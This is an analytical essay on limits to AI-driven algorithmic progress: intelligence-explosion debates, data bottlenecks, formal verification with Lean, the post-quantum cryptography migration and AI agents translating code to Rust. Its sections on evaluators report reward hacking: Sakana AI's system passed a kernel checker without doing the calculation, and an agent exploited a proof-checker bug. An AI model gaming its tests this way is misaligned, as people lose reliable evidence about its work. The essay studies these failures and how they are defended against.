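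Patel thinks the gains would spread anyway, through AI research. Researchers can measure progress in AI, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI systems could therefore become very good at AI research, as they did at mathematics, and the learning methods they found would be useful in many fields. The transformer is a precedent, because researchers invented this network design for translation and it now handles both text and images.

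Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that somebody first has to define the measure in a way that a system can't cheat. She considers this most of the work of building general AI. Patel's examples are a partial answer, since a model that quickly learns any new game probably has some general ability. But it may still have learned very little about how a hospital runs.

### Whether a better brain is enough

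In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet raises the more basic objection that intelligence always depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and few hard problems to learn from. Chollet compares improving only an AI system's "brain" to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up only the conveyor belt.

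Chollet also thinks that most of people's problem-solving ability lies outside their heads, in books, mathematics, computers and science. Building an AI system from nothing takes a whole civilisation. No individual could do it, and he sees no reason why a single AI system would do better.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. He agrees that every learner needs some experience, but not that it always needs a lot, and he thinks some learners are more general than others. Suppose three predictors watch a coin. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one kind of coin and poor for most others. Another uses a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

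chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 67%, and it adapts to a coin with any fixed bias. The last predictor is a person, who would also notice if heads and tails alternated. None of the three can predict every possible sequence, but the person can predict far more of the patterns that occur in the real world.

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also applies Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. They depend on their environment too, and even the cleverest of them has never built a rocket, yet humans, whose brains are fairly similar, have walked on the Moon.

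The Go example is weaker evidence for gains in other fields. The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million practice games in those three days. A hospital can't test that many staff rotas on its patients, and a simulated hospital is limited by what its designers know about real ones.

Vassilevska Williams's experiment with her notes on matrix multiplication supports both sides. Public AI models made no progress without the notes, so they depended on knowledge people had built up, as Chollet would expect. But with the notes, they quickly finished work her group had set aside for years. In algorithm design, at least, this counts against Chollet's claim that human brains were never much of a bottleneck.

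Chollet has since made his position more precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. He also introduced ARC, visual puzzles that each require working out a new rule from a few examples. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet says that a system that passes the first version of ARC has more than zero "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

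Chollet thinks that intelligence has a ceiling. In a post discussed in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing makes little difference. Towell takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to this limit. Machines have better memory and speed, but Chollet thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

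Towell disagrees about the tools. A notebook can store 500 facts about a protein, but a person can consider only about seven at once, so they would miss a pattern that depends on all 500. AlphaFold can find such patterns. It learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures, so it didn't need to be better than people at learning from a few examples. If Chollet is right about the ceiling, it matters most in fields with few examples.

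Chollet expects AI to speed up science, and The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that does this and improves through experience. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

### What more thinking can do without more data

Data may be a bottleneck. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses a mathematical model to show why a system can't overcome that limit by redesigning itself. Benthall is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a system's intelligence could grow explosively if improvements did not become too hard to make. Benthall asks how hard it is to improve at prediction, which is part of being intelligent in any field.

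An ideal predictor follows Bayes' theorem:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. The result, P(H|D), is the updated probability of the hypothesis.

Suppose a researcher gives a new drug a 10% chance of working. Patients recover 80% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. One recovery raises the chance that the drug works to 18%, and five in a row raise it to 78%. A superintelligence that started from the same 10% and saw the same five recoveries would also arrive at 78%. To become more certain, it would need more patients or other data.

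Benthall lists four ways to improve at prediction:

| Factor | Limit | What a system can do by redesigning itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Improve until the calculation is perfect |
| Speed | The hardware | Improve until the hardware is the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Nothing, since any good reason to change it would be data |
| Data | None known | Nothing on its own, since it has to interact with the world |

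Benthall concludes that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings, but adds that this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

Benthall shared the paper on an online forum, where several readers objected in a discussion also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*. One pointed out that a limit far above human ability still allows enormous gains. Another wrote that nobody with limited memory can apply the theorem exactly, so much of the skill is in finding good approximations, and that a system can learn a good prior from earlier data. An AI system with internet access would also start with more data than it could process.

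Weather forecasting supports the sceptics. ECMWF's trained model overtook the physics-based one by learning from old records, which evidently contained useful information that the older model had missed.

AI research gives Benthall some support. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In the first stage of training language models, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. However, the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. Neither requires new measurements of the world, so an AI system could do much of this work itself.

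Benthall's model covers questions whose answers depend on facts the system hasn't observed. Mathematical theorems follow from axioms instead, so a perfect calculator would need no data to know every provable theorem. Mathematicians fall short of it only in accuracy and speed, the two factors a system can improve by redesigning itself. The same is true of designing an algorithm for an exactly stated problem, since the definitions settle whether it is correct and how its running time grows. Benthall doesn't divide fields this way, but the model implies a much tighter limit for medicine and economics, which have to wait for measurements, than for mathematics.

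### One insight or thousands

Even a field that needs no new data may need many ideas. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book collecting their 2008 online debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree about whether one system could supply those ideas. The economist Robin Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries.

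The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to carrying out such a plan. His team built computer tools meant to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more big ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

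Hanson makes the same point with an analogy to cities. A city works well when people get lots of details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory to make one city suddenly far better than all the others. He thinks minds are similar, with many parts that depend on one another, so he expects AI to improve gradually, with most innovations spreading among many organisations.

Yudkowsky replies that AI is different because it could change the mind that does the work, whereas Engelbart's tools left his researchers' brains unchanged. If an AI system improves the algorithm behind its own memory, it can do better at every later task, including the next improvement. He also points out that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people far surpass other primates in many fields. Hanson answers that being able to rewrite itself does not give an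 AI the wisdom to do it well.

The transformer is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since a single design led to gains in several fields. Healey's Sokoban solver fits Hanson's view better, because it improved through many small ideas. But AI agents found and tested all of those ideas in two weeks, so finding thousands of small insights may no longer require a large community of people. The agents did need reliable feedback, which a program could give them, whereas Engelbart's team needed people to find out whether its tools were useful.

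Hanson also lists conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, including "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Classic algorithms often fit this description. Kadane's algorithm, for example, rests on one idea, while a hospital's scheduling software has to reflect hundreds of local rules and habits. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker for textbook algorithms than for the larger systems that contain them.

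### Machines that already design machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that machines designing machines would be as new as it sounds. He borrows the example of Intel from the technology writer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips make those computers better at designing the next generation. This loop produced decades of growth but no explosion, and Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding thinks that even a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

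He adds that greater intelligence does not immediately make other technology better. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster. Many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, and an engine at 40% could become at most 2.5 times as efficient, however intelligent its designer. This is a good argument against the idea that every technology would improve explosively, but it is weaker for algorithms. For example, the software that plans a lorry's route may have plenty of room to improve even if the engine is near its limit.

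Yudkowsky answers arguments from precedent by saying that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, so slow ones are a poor guide to fast ones. Intel's loop still included people and could go only as fast as they did. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. In Intel's case, it includes thousands of engineers. If AI took over all their work, Intel's history would be much weaker evidence about what happens next.

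In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is still sceptical that AI's self-improvement loop can sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be about five to ten times stronger, though he says he could be wrong. One of his reasons was that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, which makes this reason less convincing but does not show that the loop can sustain itself. An earlier example of Naam's is even less convincing now. He used protein folding to illustrate how computational difficulty would hold AI back, and the essayist Gwern points to AlphaFold 2 in response.

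### What holds back each field

How much an AI system can gain by thinking better depends on how people in a field find out whether an idea works:

| Field | Main constraint | Time for a decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Reasoning | Usually seconds to hours |
| Chip design | Reasoning, then manufacturing | Hours in simulation, months for a finished chip |
| Drug discovery | Physical trials | Years |
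| Economic policy | Data | Years, and often no clean test is possible |

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. OpenAI's 2026 proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 required no experiments, and the proof checker Lean could verify it. Programmers can run new code at once and time it. But these fields are a small part of the economy. Patel puts information technology at 1% of the economy, and clearly specified coding tasks at a small fraction of that.

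**Chip design.** Engineers can prove that a new circuit gives the same outputs as an old one, and can simulate its speed, before anyone builds it. Such checks let Google accept AlphaEvolve's simplification of a circuit in its AI chip in 2025. But a new chip, unlike a new program for an existing chip, takes months to make, and only then can engineers measure how hot it gets and how many copies are faulty. Better reasoning would therefore improve each generation of chips more than it would shorten the wait for the next.

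Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months, but did not publish the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients until June 2025. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is promising, but regulators normally want larger trials before they approve a drug.

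Better reasoning could still save a lot of time by reducing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions cut that to five in ten, companies would need to test two drugs instead of ten for each one approved, though each test would take as long as before.

**Economic policy.** Governments can rarely run controlled experiments on a whole economy. US quarterly output figures from 1947 to 2020 cover about 300 quarters and only 12 recessions, which had different causes. People also change their behaviour when a policy changes, so old data can mislead. A superintelligence could probably learn more from these figures than economists have, but they would still cover only 12 recessions. Wu's point about measures applies here too, since voters disagree about how much growth, employment and equality matter. The recent evidence is only indirect. In November 2026,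 for example, METR found that AI models were weak at some tasks that require judgement.

A field that progresses slowly can still replace its algorithms quickly. AlphaFold 2 displaced older programs for predicting protein structures, although clinical trials take as long as ever. An AI system might similarly find a much faster way to solve the equations in an economist's model, but the economist would still have to wait for data to find out whether the model was right.

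## What does replacement require besides a better algorithm?

An economist whose AI system finds a faster way to solve some equations can start using it the same day. Most replacements take longer. People have to state exactly what the new algorithm should do and check that it does it. Then everyone who relies on the old one has to switch, which can take decades.

### Stating the problem

A specification for sorting needs only two conditions. The output has to contain the same items as the input, and the items have to be in order. Neither is enough alone, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the second, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the first.

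*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that AI has advanced fastest where people supply such conditions in advance. It places FunSearch and AlphaEvolve on the second of four levels of autonomy because they search on their own but people choose the problem and the evaluator. Systems on the third level can also build their own libraries of reusable functions. A system on the fourth would choose its own problems, invent new concepts and revise its own standard of success, but the paper finds no current system at that level.

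They blame a vocabulary gap, which is the difficulty of inventing a useful concept, and a verifier gap, which is the difficulty of judging one before anyone can measure its value. By their definition, a new concept has to make up for the effort of defining it across a whole family of problems, and make some problems solvable that the same amount of searching could not solve before. Suppose a data structure takes 100 lines of code to define and saves 10 lines in every program that uses it. Across 15 programs it saves 50 lines, but a search for the shortest version of a single program would reject it for adding 90 lines.

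J. W. J. Williams introduced the heap in 1964 for sorting. Heaps are rarely the fastest way to sort, so an evaluator that only timed sorting programs might have discarded the idea. Donald Johnson later used the heap as a priority queue to speed up Dijkstra's algorithm.

Cao and Yang did not test their argument with an experiment, but the results of October 2026 are consistent with it. In those results, AI systems answered questions that people had already stated exactly, such as whether 3SUM has an algorithm with an exponent below 2. The two gaps are less of an obstacle to replacing an existing algorithm than to starting a new field, because the problem the algorithm solves is already known.

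Old programs often do more than anyone has written down. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models* that a search cannot recover a property its evaluator ignores. Suppose a delivery company's route planner keeps lorries away from a school in the afternoon because a programmer added that rule years ago. If the evaluator scores only distance, the search will find shorter routes that go past the school. Neither more computing power nor a better checker would help. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of what to evaluate as a separate problem that comes before checking.

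### When a search exploits its evaluator

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote kernels, small programs for graphics chips. The company reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions, but users who tried one found that it was about three times slower.

The evaluator ran a trusted version of each calculation, ran the new kernel, and compared the two outputs. Outside programmers found that a kernel could pass without doing the calculation by reusing memory that still held the trusted version's answer. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the evaluator and revised its claims.

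A kernel that skips the calculation is very fast, so a search that rewards speed will favour it over every kernel that does the calculation. A search that tries more candidates is also more likely to find such a flaw, so a more capable system needs a better evaluator. The known fixes are simple. Engineers can clear the memory between runs, test each kernel on fresh inputs, and reject any result that would require the chip to read data faster than it can, but they have to think of each loophole before the search finds it.

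### Testing and proof

Even an honest evaluator can test only a sample of inputs. An algorithm that takes two 32-bit numbers, for example, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Rare mistakes can survive years of use. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that TimSort, a standard sorting method in Python, Java and Android, was correct. They failed because the method had a bug, and they built a list of about 67 million items that crashed the Java version.

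A formal proof covers every input, but proving most software correct used to take too much work. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, and finished in 2009. AI has greatly reduced that work. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the creator of the Lean proof checker, describes how a general-purpose AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input.

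A proof of correctness covers only the properties in its specification. The most obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a file gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet that requirement, so someone still has to measure how much smaller the files get.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much formal checking can catch. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

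About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

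For algorithms, such a mistake could lie in the definition of a step. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 that a program could factor a number in very few steps if multiplying two numbers of any length counted as one step. A formal proof about that machine would be correct but would not help anyone factor numbers on a real computer.

Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript sets out to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones across the whole release, though Xena saw no reason to expect the formal statements to fail such a check.

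For the most important results, people do check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, reviewed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and expected it to stand, but said researchers still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what its authors said it did. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an independent group to do this, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the hypothesis.

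The length of a statement also matters. A specification of sorting fits on a few lines, but according to Xena, the formal statement of one famous theorem about symmetry relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Someone who wants to know what Lean has verified about that theorem has to read all of them.

The checker can also contain bugs. In 2026, AI systems got good at finding them, including in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one response, a new kernel called con-leche. Under close supervision by the engineer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote con-leche and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Lean's main library, but it has not replaced the official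 kernel. Lean now ships with both because a bug in one is unlikely to affect the other.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But an agent did exploit a bug in a proof checker in the experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, so using con-leche seems a reasonable precaution.

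### How broken encryption becomes obsolete

Once people trust a new algorithm, they still have to adopt it. The move to post-quantum cryptography is a well-documented case involving algorithms that billions of devices use.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can factor very large numbers. Elliptic-curve methods depend on a related problem being hard to solve. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would solve both problems quickly on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one.

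A slow algorithm still works, so each user can decide whether switching to a faster one is worth the trouble. A broken encryption method also runs as before, but it no longer keeps anything secret. Its users can't choose when this happens, because a single attacker with a better algorithm can break the method, possibly without announcing it.

The damage also reaches backwards. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer is available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as a simple inequality. A migration comes too late if

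years the data must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until the attack

Suppose medical records have to stay secret for 25 years and a large quantum computer arrives in 2040. An attacker could then read any records intercepted since 2015 before their 25 years were up. A hospital that finished its migration in 2035 would have left 20 years of records exposed.

The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after eight years of public competition. Its draft transition plan from that November would deprecate the most common form of RSA and comparable elliptic-curve methods after 2030, so agencies could still use them but at some risk. It would disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. The plan is for the federal government, but many companies follow NIST's standards.

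Finding better algorithms takes little of this time. Organisations first have to find where they use the old methods, which may be deep inside software from suppliers that no longer exist. Some devices, such as cars and industrial controllers, have keys built into their chips and will need new hardware. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one.

The new methods also take up more space. A common elliptic-curve signature, which proves who sent a message, is 64 bytes long. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main replacement, is 2,420 bytes. A web browser may have to check about five signatures when it connects to a site, so their total size would grow from 320 bytes to about 12,000. That is acceptable on a laptop but difficult for a smart card or a radio sensor.

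The change has been quick where a few companies control both ends of a connection. By October 2025, more than half of the web traffic that people sent through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. This required only software updates by browser makers and server operators. But hardly any websites had moved to post-quantum signatures, which also require new certificates from the organisations that vouch for each site.

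Even after researchers publish an attack on an algorithm, replacing it can take many years. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a weakness in SHA-1, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Twelve years later, a team from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same fingerprint. NIST's deadline for removing SHA-1 is the end of 2030, 25 years after the first attack.

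### Whether AI has changed the timetable

The AI results published by early December 2026 give no reason to move NIST's dates, since none of those that Basu and Sabin reviewed broke any widely used encryption. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not help an attacker either. NIST estimates that the best known method for breaking the common form of RSA on ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² steps. Writing the same problem as a logical formula in the most direct way takes over a million variables, and OpenAI's algorithm would need roughly 2^967,000 steps for a formula that size, even with a favourable constant.

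AI could still affect the timetable by reducing the size of the quantum computer needed for an attack. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking the common form of RSA would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to less than one million, without assuming better hardware. AI systems good at designing algorithms might reduce it further.

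They might also break the replacements. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST's main new standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. People have studied these problems for much longer than the one behind SIKE, but the AI results of 2026 are a reminder that decades of failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is hard. NIST has chosen a backup, HQC, that doesn't depend on lattices. A second migration would also be much faster than the first for organisations that design their systems to make encryption methods easy to swap.

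### Certified software

In aviation and medicine, a company may also need a regulator's approval to change an algorithm. The main standard for airliner software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. For example, developers have to trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise every condition that affects a decision. If they replace a routine, they have to redo the evidence for everything the change affects. Nobody can trace the millions of learned numbers in a neural network to requirements, so a trained model is harder to certify than a new program written by a person or an AI.

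These rules can change. A supplement to the aviation standard lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests, which would favour AI systems that write proofs. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance that lets makers of AI-based medical devices get a plan for future software updates approved, then make those updates without a new application each time.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

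In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument from delays like these. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly, because diffusion can go only as fast as people and institutions change.

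Electricity is a historical example of replacement requiring more than a better technology. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods were available, but organisations preferred models they could understand, and few wanted to risk a hidden mistake.

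Developers can have a measurable target and plenty of data and still get a misleading score. A widely used American hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the problem first.

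The argument fits cryptography and medicine well, but it is less convincing for algorithms that a single organisation controls. Google could introduce AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula across its data centres without asking anyone outside the company, and no user had to learn anything new. While an electric factory needed a new building, the formula replaced one calculation in a system that otherwise stayed the same.

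### AI that does the switching

Narayanan and Kapoor treat adoption as work for people, but AI can now do some of it. Programmers have put off replacing old software largely because rewriting and testing it takes so much work. In November 2026, Google showed how much of that work AI agents could take over.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, describes two projects. In one, AI agents translated Zircon, an operating system kernel, into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Zircon was mostly in C++, an older language that makes those errors easy, and about a quarter of it was already in Rust. The agents translated the rest in two weeks, into about 800,000 lines of Rust. The result passed all of the kernel's unit tests, which check its parts one at a time, and started up on real hardware.

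The other project was a program that decodes compressed video. The agents' Rust version matched the original's output bit for bit but ran four times slower. When engineers gave them a speed target and tools for measuring where the time went, the agents produced a version 20 to 30% faster than the original. They had first optimised only what the specification covered, as Yang and colleagues would predict.

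Google also guarded against the kind of cheating that fooled Sakana. The agents had to pass the original tests, which they could not change, and could convert a module only after the modules it depended on had compiled. This stopped them from replacing a difficult part with an empty placeholder.

These projects show that AI can make switching much easier, at least when the old program can serve as the specification. Google's security team used the old program this way when it replaced giflib, a library for reading image files. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the team used differential fuzzing, which feeds large numbers of generated inputs to both programs and compares the results. The new version ran about as fast as the old one and removed a source of security flaws, though the AI translations still needed human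 oversight. Human experts also took part in the November projects, according to Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*.

But a translation is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. When a new algorithm gives different answers, as a new weather model or scheduling rule does, people can't use the old program to judge which answers are better. They need another test, which in medicine may be a clinical trial.

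AI could shorten the cryptography migration in the same way, by searching old code for RSA, replacing it and testing the result. Aircraft makers could use AI to write much of the evidence that certification requires. But regulators still have to decide what evidence they will accept from an AI system, and manufacturers still have to replace devices whose keys nobody can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades is therefore more plausible for hardware and regulated uses than for software that its owner can test and update alone.
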